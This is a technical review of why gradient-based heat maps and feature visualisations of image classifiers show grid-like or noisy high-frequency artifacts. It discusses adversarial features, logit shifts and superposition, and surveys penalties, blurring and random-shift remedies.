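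In a vision transformer, the kernel and the stride are the same size, as in the 2 by 2 example, so each pixel belongs to exactly one patch and nothing forces the gradients on either side of a patch border to match. Any pattern that repeats from patch to patch has a period of 16 pixels. Its lowest frequency is therefore 14 cycles across a 224-pixel image, compared with 112 for a checkerboard, and its other frequencies are multiples of 14. The heat maps could therefore have an obvious grid and still score low on a measure of average frequency. The patch filters are also fairly smooth after training. *LeViT* attributes this to training on slightly shifted copies of the same photograph, which pushes neighbouring weights towards similar values.

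The measurements fit this account but don't prove it. Mehrpanah and colleagues found a lower expected frequency for the raw gradient of a vision transformer than for that of a ResNet-50. They also trained two vision transformers from scratch on Imagenette, one with ReLU and one with GELU, a smoother alternative that most transformers use. Their theory predicts more high frequencies for ReLU, but the ReLU version had the lower expected frequency, 0.239 against 0.248. They suggest this is because transformers correspond to a different kernel from the one in the proof. In these measurements, the activation function mattered less than the architecture.

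*DAVE* (2026), a method for explaining vision transformers, treats grid-like artifacts as a known problem and links them to both the patches and attention, the operation that sets how much each patch draws on every other. The attention weights depend on the image, so the gradient combines the effect of a pixel under the current weights with the effect of the weights changing. DAVE filters out the second effect. *LibraGrad* (2024) likewise attributes inaccurate heat maps to transformer components that disrupt the flow of gradients in the backward pass, but it doesn't measure frequencies.

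*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) found that transformers rely less on fine texture than convolutional networks and still perform well on images without high frequencies. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) nevertheless found that the effective part of adversarial changes spread over the whole spectrum for transformers, while for a ResNet it centred on low frequencies. In the experiment by Fel and colleagues, images synthesised for a vision transformer also had an excess of high frequencies that was absent from those synthesised for older convolutional networks. A smoother raw gradient evidently does not guarantee a smoother image after many steps of following it. The natural counterpart to the pooling experiments would be to change the patch size, or let the patches overlap, and measure the spectrum again.

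## Are the artifacts noise, or a true record of what the network responds to?

Researchers disagree about whether the high frequencies in a gradient are noise, partly because they use the word "noise" differently. A fine pattern may raise the score when added to an image, influence predictions on ordinary photographs, or help the network get those predictions right. A pattern can have some of these effects without the others. For example, adding the checkerboard from a stride-2 layer to an image changes the output even of an untrained network, which has learned nothing about any class.

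### The Taylor test

Muzellec and colleagues argue that the high frequencies carry no information. Their test uses the linear approximation behind the simplest heat maps, also called a first-order Taylor approximation. It predicts that changing the image by $\varepsilon$ gives a score of $f(x)+\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f(x)$. They removed all frequencies above a cut-off $\sigma$ from the gradient and measured the error of the resulting prediction:

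$$\zeta(x,\sigma)=\lVert f(x+\varepsilon)-\big(f(x)+\varepsilon\cdot\nabla_\sigma f(x)\big)\rVert_2$$

They then divided this by the error with the full gradient, so a value of 1 means filtering left the error unchanged. The cut-offs ranged from 224 (no filtering) to 5. As controls, they replaced the gradient with zeros, a shuffled copy of itself, or uniform noise.

On a ResNet-50, the filtered gradients had errors close to 1, and all the controls had larger errors. On a vision transformer and on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the controls using zeros and shuffled values had about ten times the error of the most heavily filtered gradient. Smooth blobs at random positions had at least twice its error, so smoothness alone does not explain its lower error. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative and "can be considered as noise".

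Whether this follows depends on $\varepsilon$. Their description of the test mentions different values of $\varepsilon$ but not how they chose its direction, which matters a lot. The table shows the error that filtering introduces when half of the gradient's energy lies above the cut-off, relative to the change that the full gradient predicts.

| Change to the image | Error from filtering |
|---|---|
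| Smooth, with nothing above the cut-off | 0% |
| Random noise, equally strong at all frequencies | 71% (typical sizes) |
| Along the gradient | 50% |
| Along the gradient's high-frequency part only | 100% |

Judging by the published results, the changes $\varepsilon$ were probably mostly smooth. If $\varepsilon$ had been the same number at every pixel, shuffling the gradient would have made no difference, because only the sum of its values would have mattered. If $\varepsilon$ had been random noise, the squared error would have grown with the energy missing from the gradient. A tenfold larger error for an all-zero gradient would then mean that the filtered-out frequencies held at most about 1% of the gradient's energy, which hardly fits the broad spectra in the same paper. For a smooth change, high frequencies in the gradient cannot affect the prediction, whether or not the network responds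 to them.

In either case, the test has little bearing on adversarial examples, which follow the gradient or its sign and can fool a network even when much stronger random noise does not. Repeating the Taylor test with $\varepsilon$ along the gradient would show how much of the effect of an adversarial change can be predicted from the low frequencies.

### Reliance on fine detail

In their paper on complexity and faithfulness, Mehrpanah and colleagues argue instead that grain in the gradient reflects the network's reliance on high-frequency information for its predictions. They ran the rounded-ReLU experiment from ten random starting points on several image collections, including Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs 32 pixels wide, in ten classes). On every collection, the expected frequency of the gradient rose on average as the ReLU's corner became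 sharper. The grain is therefore a systematic property of the trained network, not an accident of the gradient computation.

This evidence is too weak to establish "reliance", though. Nobody can compute the full spectrum of a large network's function, so Mehrpanah and colleagues infer it from the spectrum of the gradient. The experiment shows that small, fine-grained changes to an image can change the score sharply, but not that fine detail in photographs decides the label. Testing that would require removing the detail and checking whether the predictions change.

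Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by splitting each image into two, one with all the waves up to $r$ cycles per image and one with the rest. With $r=12$, the network classified some images correctly from the high-frequency version but incorrectly from the low-frequency version. To a person, the low-frequency version looks almost the same as the original, while the high-frequency version is mostly black. Such images are rare. Wang (2020), in *High-frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks*, a summary for a wider audience, reports about 600 of them.

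They also trained new networks on only one of the two versions and tested them on unaltered images.

| Radius $r$ | Test accuracy, trained on low frequencies | Test accuracy, trained on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. Every network classified at least 93% of its own training images correctly, so the high-frequency networks learned something, but from $r=8$ upwards almost none of it carried over to whole images. The comparison puts these networks at a disadvantage, because they were trained only on images with low frequencies removed. The best low-frequency network was still about 8 percentage points less accurate than one trained on whole images, which suggests that the finest detail helps a little.

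How much high-frequency detail helps a network classify images depends on the dataset. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-18s while randomly deleting frequencies from the training images. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet) and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest quarter had little or no effect on TinyImageNet or ImageNet. A network can therefore learn to classify ImageNet photographs without their finest detail, though one trained on unaltered images may still use it.

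Fine detail seems to matter more for detecting objects than for classifying them. When Wang and colleagues blurred an object detector's input by removing the high frequencies, its mean average precision, a standard score for detection, fell from 35.6% to 27.5%. With only the high frequencies, it scored 10.7%. People also found some small objects in the blurred images hard to make out. But in 1,684 of the images, the detector recognised some objects better after blurring, for no reason that a person could see.

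### Fragile features that predict the label

A pattern that people can't see may still be good evidence for a class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this precise. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

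$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives even the most damaging change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$, such as all changes below a certain size:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features over non-robust ones.

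To test whether networks use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, and chose another class, such as "cat". They made a small adversarial change to the photograph so that a standard network classified it as "cat", and stored the result under that label. They did this for the whole collection, trained a new network on it from scratch, and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. If adversarial changes were meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing useful.

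| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial, new class fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the best evidence, even though it has the lowest accuracy. In that version, every dog might be labelled "cat", so a network that learned from the visible animal would get real dogs wrong. With random classes, a little correct information about the visible object can leak into the training set, although Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Gabriel Goh that found that the effect was small.

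In the reverse experiment, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network (one trained on adversarial examples to resist them) responded as it did to the original image. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images had good accuracy and considerable resistance to attack. When they used a standard network to make the images, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance. A network's vulnerability to attack therefore depends partly on which features its training images contain.

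Ilyas and colleagues write that methods that force explanations to look natural, including those in *Feature Visualization*, "actually hide features" that are predictive for standard models. If they are right, a cleaned-up explanation of such a model leaves out some of the features the model uses.

However, the adversarial changes in these experiments were small but not necessarily fine-grained. Wang and colleagues proposed that the fragile features are the high frequencies of the image, and tested this by smoothing the kernels in a network's first layer. Accuracy under a standard attack rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarial training achieved 40.3% under the same attack. If high frequencies were the whole cause, smoothing even one layer should have helped more. Wang and colleagues conclude that high frequencies are one of several causes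 of the vulnerability.

Later work disputes what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a fine pattern in an explanation might be a fragment of a familiar object. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are generally useful. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

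Some adversarial examples don't involve predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that could not be used to train a new network to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights.

### The logit-shift argument

Even a gradient that describes a logit perfectly may be misleading about the network's predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that one can add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit without changing any probability:

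$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{S_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}}=P_c(x)$$

The gradient of the logit, however, becomes $\nabla S_c+\nabla g$, and $g$ can be anything. Suppose $g$ is a weighted sum of the pixels, with large weights that alternate between positive and negative in a checkerboard pattern. The network would classify every image as before, but every class's heat map would contain a checkerboard, and feature visualisation would fill the picture with one. If $g$ were instead minus the "bee" logit, the new "bee" logit would be 0 for every image and its heat map would be blank.

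Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered a VGG19 network by adding to every logit ten times the sum of the activations in the top-left position of the final pooling layer. They used Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from the activations and gradients of a late convolutional layer. The maps for the altered logits highlighted the top-left corner of the picture, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The maps for the probabilities did not change. Further training would not undo the alteration, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities.

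The gradient of a probability shows why it is immune:

$$\nabla P_c=P_c\Big(\nabla S_c-\sum_j P_j\,\nabla S_j\Big)$$

The shift adds $\nabla g$ to both terms in the brackets, so it cancels. It also cancels in the difference between two logits, so asking why the bee score is higher than the wasp score is safer than asking why the bee score is high.

The gradient of a class's probability nearly vanishes when the network is almost certain of that class. With two classes and $P_c=0.999$, it is about a thousandth of the gradient of the logit difference. Probabilities can also have the small, steep ripples that differentiation amplifies. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding such a ripple to the training loss (the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability) barely changes the loss but can greatly change its gradient.

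The argument proves only that logit gradients can be uninformative. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the results of gradient-based methods varied considerably between logits and probabilities, and that logits gave better localisation. So the logits of ordinary networks seem to contain useful information about where things are, even though the softmax doesn't guarantee it.

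Srinivas and Fleuret suggest a reason. One can read $e^{S_c(x)}$, up to a constant, as the network's implicit estimate of how probable image $x$ is among images in class $c$. Gradient ascent on the logit then searches for the most probable image of the class. The result should look natural if the estimate is good, but may be static if it is poor. Their ordinary ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-100 (the 100-class version of CIFAR-10), assigned higher values to noisy images than to real ones.

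Srinivas and Fleuret tested this by changing how the network was trained and then synthesising images from its logits. A second, independently trained network recognised the intended class in 59.5% of the images from the ordinary network. Training that brought the implicit estimate closer to the real distribution of photographs raised this figure to 72.8%, and training that pushed the estimate away lowered the figure to 16.4%. But a simple penalty on the size of the gradient raised it to 80.1%, and they could not explain why. A better implicit estimate seems to help, but it may not be the main reason some networks produce cleaner images.

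### The spectrum of adversarial perturbations

Because people can't see adversarial changes, many researchers have assumed they are high-frequency. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) offers a measurement and a proof in support. The paper tested four attacks on 200 CIFAR-10 images and found the largest changes at middle and high frequencies. However, it divided each change by the image's own coefficient at that frequency, and photographs have much smaller coefficients at high frequencies. If an image has a coefficient of 100 at a low frequency and 1 at a high one, changing both by 0.5 counts as a 0.5% change at the low frequency and a 50% change at the high one. A perturbation equally strong at every frequency would therefore appear concentrated at high frequencies.

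The proof doesn't help either. It shows that the total change to the pixels is at least as large as the change to the lowest Fourier coefficient, and infers that attackers should avoid low frequencies. But the same bound holds for every coefficient:

$$|X_k-X'_k|=\Big|\sum_n (x_n-x'_n)\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}\Big|\le\sum_n|x_n-x'_n|$$

It gives an attacker no reason to prefer one frequency over another.

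Maiya and colleagues found that the answer depends on the dataset. For ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, the gradients that attacks follow were concentrated at higher frequencies, but for TinyImageNet and ImageNet they were in the lower-middle range. When the researchers restricted attacks to one frequency at a time, high frequencies were more effective only against the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. They attribute the common belief that attacks rely on high frequencies to early experiments, mostly on CIFAR-10, in which blurring or JPEG compression seemed to stop attacks.

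"Low" here is relative to a scale from 0 to 63, which Maiya and colleagues use to number the frequencies within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The lower half of that scale includes waves only four pixels long, so lower-middle frequencies can look quite fine-grained in an ImageNet photograph. Their main attack also keeps only the sign of each pixel's change, which leaks some energy into higher frequencies. Their results do not contradict those of Muzellec and colleagues, who found that gradient-based heat maps have more high-frequency power than other heat maps, but not that most of their power is at high frequencies.

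*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) broadly confirms the dependence on the dataset. In its experiments, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks were vulnerable at both low and high frequencies, while TinyImageNet networks were much more vulnerable at low frequencies. The paper adds that the network's bias towards some frequencies matters.

Attackers can also choose low frequencies. Maiya and colleagues credit Guo and colleagues with the first such attack, and report that Sharma and colleagues then succeeded with low-frequency attacks on defended networks. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), several studies found that adversarial training with high-frequency perturbations left networks more vulnerable to low-frequency ones. So an explanation method that allows only smooth changes can still return an adversarial example.

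### Superposition

Recent work traces some adversarial examples to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. If 100 features share 20 neurons, their directions must overlap, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. Most features are inactive in ordinary images, so this interference stays small. But an attacker can slightly activate many features at once, so that their interference adds up in a target feature. For example, if 400 features each overlap with the target by 0.05 and each rises by 0.1, the target appears to rise by 2.

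Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, using small networks with 100 features and 20 neurons. Making the features rarer in the training data increased superposition, and vulnerability mostly rose with it. Vulnerability dipped where pairs of features shared an axis in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

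The evidence for a full-sized ResNet-18 is less direct, because nobody can adjust superposition in a real network. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks meant to split activations into separate features. In the last group of layers, clean images activated about 126 of these features on average, and images from a strong attack activated about 351. This is consistent with attacks working through many features at once, but it could also be a side effect of unusual inputs.

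Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, go further and predict the attack itself. In a two-layer linear network with encoder weights $W_e$, the most efficient change for turning class $j$ into class $k$ is

$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

where $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions that the output layer uses for the two classes. The attacks that gradient ascent found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, and so no need for superposition, 1,000 attempts produced no successful adversarial example.

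Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. From the overlaps between class directions, they predicted how an attack would affect the logits of classes that were neither its source nor its target. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The clearest result therefore comes from a network with an unusually narrow layer, which was only 58.7% accurate. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

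Gorton and Lewis use superposition to give another interpretation of the mislabelled training sets of Ilyas and colleagues. They suggest that an adversarial change activates an interfering mixture of useful features, from which a new network can still learn. In their account, adversarial changes look like high-frequency noise because the features in the mixture have nothing in common except that they overlap with the target. This explains why the mixture looks meaningless, but not why it should be fine-grained, since unrelated features could also be smooth.

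### Which artifacts each position explains

The case for noise is strongest for regular grids. They appear in untrained networks and over flat images, so they can't record anything the network has learned about its classes. The irregular grain in the heat maps of ReLU networks better fits the account of Mehrpanah and colleagues. It is a true record of where the score is steep, but not necessarily of the details that decided the label.

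Fragile predictive features are the best explanation for invisible changes that flip a network's prediction when a second network can learn from those changes or makes the same mistake. Superposition may also explain some of these cases. If the changes affect no other network, they may exploit bugs in the original network's weights. Fine detail in the changes is not a reliable sign of any of these causes.

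The static in synthesised images is the hardest to trace to a cause, because maximising a logit can accumulate grids, fragile features and anything all the logits share. Comparisons could help separate these. A pattern that also appears with an untrained copy of the network probably comes from the architecture, and one that disappears when the difference between two logits is maximised instead comes from a shared component. A pattern that also activates an independently trained network is more likely to be a predictive feature, provided the two networks don't downsample in the same way.

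## How do penalties, blurring and random shifts suppress the artifacts?

The oldest remedy for static in synthesised images is to subtract a penalty from the score:

$$\max_x \; a(x)-\lambda R(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the response of the chosen neuron or class, $R(x)$ is large for images one wants to avoid, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Simonyan and colleagues used the sum of squared pixel values as $R(x)$, which does not single out fine patterns. Shuffling the pixels leaves that sum unchanged, so a checkerboard gets the same penalty as the same pixels rearranged with the dark ones on one side and the light ones on the other.

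Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, start from the same objective but use a looser version in practice. They take an ordinary gradient step and then apply an operation $r$ that makes the image slightly more regular:

$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right)$$

The operation can be, for example, a blur or a rule that sets unimportant pixels to zero. This version is more general because the operation need not correspond to any penalty $R$.

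### Total variation

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used it to reconstruct photographs from a network's internal activations, a task with the same artifacts as feature visualisation. For one colour channel, their penalty is

$$R(x)=\sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}$$

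With $\beta=1$ this is total variation in the strict sense, and with $\beta=2$ it is the sum of squared differences.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 99,904 pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours. In a checkerboard whose squares differ by 1/255, too little to see, the absolute differences add up to 99,904/255, or about 392. A vertical edge from black to white has one full step in each of the 224 rows, so its penalty is only 224. The formula above combines each pixel's two differences before adding, which lowers the checkerboard's penalty to about 278, still more than the edge's. If the differences are squared, the edge has the larger penalty.

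| Pattern | Absolute differences | Squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard with steps of 1/255 | 392 | 1.5 |
| Sharp edge from black to white | 224 | 224 |
| The same edge as a ramp of ten equal steps | 224 | 22 |

Penalising the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels gives faint, widespread static a large penalty, and gives an edge the same penalty whether it is sharp or blurred. If the differences are squared, the static gets almost no penalty and sharp edges are penalised more than blurred ones.

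The exponent also determines whether the penalty can eliminate a pattern completely. In the earlier linear example, moving every input by one grey level in the direction of its weight raised the score by 590. Suppose the signs of the weights form a checkerboard. Neighbouring pixels then differ by two levels, and the absolute differences in the three colours add up to about 2,350. The score and the absolute penalty both grow in proportion to the pattern's strength, so once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.25, the penalty outweighs the gain in score at any strength. At that $\lambda$, the penalty for a black-to-white edge is about 170 points of score. The squared penalty grows with the square of the pattern's strength, so for a faint enough pattern the gain in score is always larger than the penalty, and the best strength is $16/\lambda$ grey levels. Reducing it to one level takes $\lambda=16$, which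 raises the penalty for the same edge to about 10,800.

Mahendran and Vedaldi nevertheless settled on $\beta=2$, because $\beta=1$ produced other artifacts. When a network downsamples, some pixels affect its output much more than others. Those pixels have to take particular values, while the penalty largely determines the rest. With $\beta=1$, the solution with the lowest penalty is often an isolated spike. Summing absolute differences gives a single white pixel on black a penalty of 4, and raising its four neighbours to a quarter of its brightness increases the penalty to 6. With squared differences, the same change lowers the penalty from 4 to 3, so brightness changes spread out and the spikes disappear, but edges look washed out. Their longer follow-up, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015), found that $\beta=1.5$ also removed the spikes, but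 kept 2 as the default.

In their 2014 experiments, they also measured how much the penalty reduces accuracy. They inverted every layer of an AlexNet-like network for 100 photographs, using three penalty weights. They defined the error as the distance between the activations of the reconstruction and those of the original, expressed as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two different photographs.

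| Layer | Weight 0.5 | Weight 5 | Weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| Fourth convolution | 14.9% | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| Final layer (class scores) | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

For the last eight layers, Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the largest penalty weight by eye, because it made the pictures easier to recognise. It gave a higher error than the smallest weight at each of these layers. With a much weaker penalty, the activations still matched very accurately, but the images barely resembled photographs. Many images produce almost the same activations, and the penalty favours a smooth one, so it supplies information that the activations do not contain.

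### Blurring the image as it forms

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and the weights follow a bell curve of width $\sigma$. A wave of frequency $f$ keeps its position but has its amplitude multiplied by

$$g(f)=e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}$$

A Gaussian blur with a $\sigma$ of 1 pixel reduces stripes at the highest frequency, 0.5 cycles per pixel, to 0.7% of their amplitude. A wave 20 pixels long, with a frequency of 0.05, keeps 95%. These losses compound over repeated blurs. A hundred blurs with a $\sigma$ of 1 pixel are equivalent to one with a $\sigma$ of 10, so after 100 steps the slow wave also has only 0.7% of its amplitude left unless the gradient restores it.

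Usually the gradient does renew it. If each step adds the same amount $G$ to a wave and the blur then multiplies the total by $g$, the wave settles at

$$\frac{g}{1-g}\,G$$

The slow wave levels off at about 20 times the size of a single step, and the fastest stripes level off at less than a hundredth of that size. Without blurring, both would keep growing at the same rate. Repeated blurring therefore limits how much each frequency can build up, and limits fine patterns much more. Blurring the gradient before each step, instead of blurring the image, is a form of preconditioning and sets no such limit.

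Yosinski and colleagues used narrow blurs, with widths of 0.5 or 1 pixel, and applied them only every fourth step to save computing time. They combined the blurs with a slight shrinking of all pixel values and with rules that set weak or unimportant pixels to zero. They then tried 300 random combinations of settings and picked four by looking at the results. Their favourite was nearly pure blurring, with a width of 1 pixel and hardly any shrinking. They write that one can guess the class from a set of such images in nearly every case, but they report no test with independent viewers, and they chose the images for the other classes by hand.

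Blurring also softens edges, because it weakens the high frequencies that form them as well as those that form noise. After one Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, a sharp edge takes about 2.6 pixels to rise from 10% to 90% of its full height. After 100 such blurs, it takes about 26 pixels if optimisation doesn't sharpen the edge again in between. *Feature Visualization* describes this loss of legitimate detail as the main drawback of frequency penalties.

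A bilateral filter reduces the damage by also looking at brightness. It replaces the pixel $x_p$ at position $p$ with an average in which a neighbour at position $q$ has the weight

$$e^{-\lvert p-q\rvert^2/2\sigma_s^2}\;e^{-(x_p-x_q)^2/2\sigma_r^2}$$

The first factor is the ordinary Gaussian blur. The second gives almost no weight to neighbours of very different brightness. With $\sigma_r=0.1$, it multiplies the weight of a pixel on the far side of a black-to-white edge by $e^{-50}$, so the edge stays sharp. In a checkerboard with steps of 1/255, the factor is 0.999, so the filter blurs the pattern away as an ordinary Gaussian blur would.

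The same rule would also preserve strong static as though it were an edge. If neighbouring pixels differ by half the brightness range, the factor is about 0.000004. The filter therefore has to be applied while the static is still faint. *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (Tyka, 2016) applied the idea to GoogLeNet classes such as the tarantula and the pelican, and credited Audun Øygard and Kyle McDonald with some of the first uses of filters for this purpose. Its evidence is the pictures, some of them made for an art show, with no measured comparison with ordinary blurring. *Feature Visualization* describes the improvement as slight.

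### Penalties as low-pass filters

Squared differences and repeated blurring are both special cases of a penalty that assigns a separate price to each frequency. A natural choice of price is the inverse of the power spectrum of photographs, $S(f)$, so that frequencies which are weak in photographs become expensive. To see the effect, take a linear detector with the score $w\cdot x$. Writing $W_f$ and $X_f$ for the Fourier coefficients of the weights and the image, and leaving out constants that depend on the image size, we maximise

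$$\sum_f \overline{W_f}\,X_f-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_f\frac{|X_f|^2}{S(f)}$$

Each frequency can be solved separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$X_f=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,S(f)\,W_f$$

The gradient of a linear detector is $w$, so the best image under this penalty is the gradient multiplied by $S(f)$. Because $S(f)$ is large at low frequencies and small at high ones, the penalty acts exactly like a low-pass filter on the gradient. Changing $\lambda$ rescales the contrast of the whole image without moving the cut-off.

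To compare the methods using the same calculation, suppose the gradient is equally strong at frequencies of 0.05 and 0.5 along the rows of an image. The table shows how much weaker the higher frequency is in the final image.

| Method | Slow wave divided by fast wave |
|---|---|
| Squared pixel values | 1 |
| Squared differences | 41 |
| Inverse of a spectrum that falls as $1/f^2$ | 100 |
| Gaussian blur of width 1 at every step | about 2,700 |

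A power spectrum that falls as $1/f^2$ is a common approximation for photographs. At low frequencies, the squared-difference penalty on a wave grows as $f^2$, so the default penalty of Mahendran and Vedaldi is close to a penalty matched to this spectrum, though milder for the finest patterns. Blurring at every step is much stronger than either penalty.

Yosinski and colleagues suggest why the natural spectrum might be the right choice. In the first layer of the networks they examined, the five edge detectors with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90 on photographs, compared with 5.4 for the five with the highest. A later layer may need larger weights on the high-frequency detectors to give them comparable influence, and those weights would also amplify high frequencies in the backward pass. If the weights compensated perfectly, $W_f$ would be proportional to $1/\sqrt{S(f)}$,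 and multiplying it by $S(f)$ would give an image with the magnitudes $\sqrt{S(f)}$, the same as an average photograph. Yosinski and colleagues call their explanation tentative, and it concerns only one layer. It would add a source of high frequencies besides downsampling and sharp bends.

For a real network, the low-pass argument holds only locally, because the gradient changes as the image changes. Ascent stops when the image equals its own filtered gradient, so a pattern to which the network responds strongly enough can still pass through the filter. Penalties set separately for each frequency also depend only on magnitudes, so an edge is penalised as much as noise with the same spectrum. Total variation with $\beta=1$ and the bilateral filter can preserve edges because they also depend on how the frequency components line up.

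### Random shifts and other transformations

Random shifts (often called jitter) leave the price of a pattern alone and change which patterns raise the score. If $T_\tau$ shifts the image by a random offset $\tau$, the objective becomes

$$\max_x\;\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[a(T_\tau x)\big]$$

At each step, the program shifts the image by a single random offset and computes the gradient through the shifted image. A pattern that works only at one position relative to the network's downsampling grid therefore helps at some steps and hurts at others.

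In the earlier example, the 2 by 2 kernel has weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a stride of 2, so there are only four distinct offsets. Across these, each weight falls on each pixel once, so every pixel's average gradient is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4, or ½. The stripes and the checkerboard, which held three quarters of the energy, cancel completely and leave the flat field.

With one random offset per step, the cancellation is approximate and improves with more steps. The table shows the typical size of each part of the accumulated image, in units of the step size.

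| Steps | Flat part | Stripes and checkerboard, no shifts | Stripes and checkerboard, random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 17 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 866 | 27 |

Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, visualised networks that control robot arms. Of the simple remedies they tried, a combination of Gaussian blur, random scaling and random shifts worked best, but some of the patterns from the strided convolutions remained. This may be partly because they ran only 20 steps, too few for random offsets to average out well.

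The offsets also have to cover the whole grid. Moving the image by 0 or 1 pixel removes a pattern with a period of 2 pixels but hardly affects one with a period of 32, which networks that halve the resolution five times can produce. Mahendran and Vedaldi say jitter counteracts the heavy downsampling in early layers. In their example, the "tree frog" class of AlexNet, it produced larger and crisper structures. When they reconstructed photographs, switching jitter off for the final 50 steps slightly reduced the error.

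For a class score, or the average of a channel over the whole image, shifting mostly doesn't act as a blur, which is consistent with the crisper images it produces. In a perfectly shift-invariant network, $a(T_\tau x)$ equals $a(x)$ for every offset, so random shifts don't change the objective. They remove fine patterns that depend on the grid, but not those that the network detects everywhere. For example, suppose a shift-invariant network applies a checkerboard kernel with a stride of 1, squares the outputs and adds them up, with the image wrapping around at its borders. A checkerboard image gets the same high score wherever it lies, so random shifts don't discourage it.

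Random shifts do blur the gradient of a single neuron at a fixed position if the neuron is a linear detector, because averaging over shifts averages each weight with its neighbours.

Most recipes also rotate and rescale the image slightly, which can change the output of even a shift-invariant network. A rotation of 5 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels, enough to misalign any fine grid. Rotating and rescaling also require values between pixels, which software often computes by averaging the nearest pixels, so some of the benefit may come from blurring. At every step, *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

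Li, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards interpreting computer vision based on transformation invariant optimization*, tested rotation without any frequency penalty. They optimised an image until a ResNet-50 classified it as the target class with high confidence, then rotated it by 10 degrees, and repeated this for 36 rounds, a full turn. Ordinary gradient ascent had produced the usual fine patterns. With rotation, the image for "soccer ball" contained recognisable hexagons, and images for other classes showed the dimples of a golf ball and the paths of a maze. Li and colleagues don't separate the effect of rotation from that of resampling the image 36 times.

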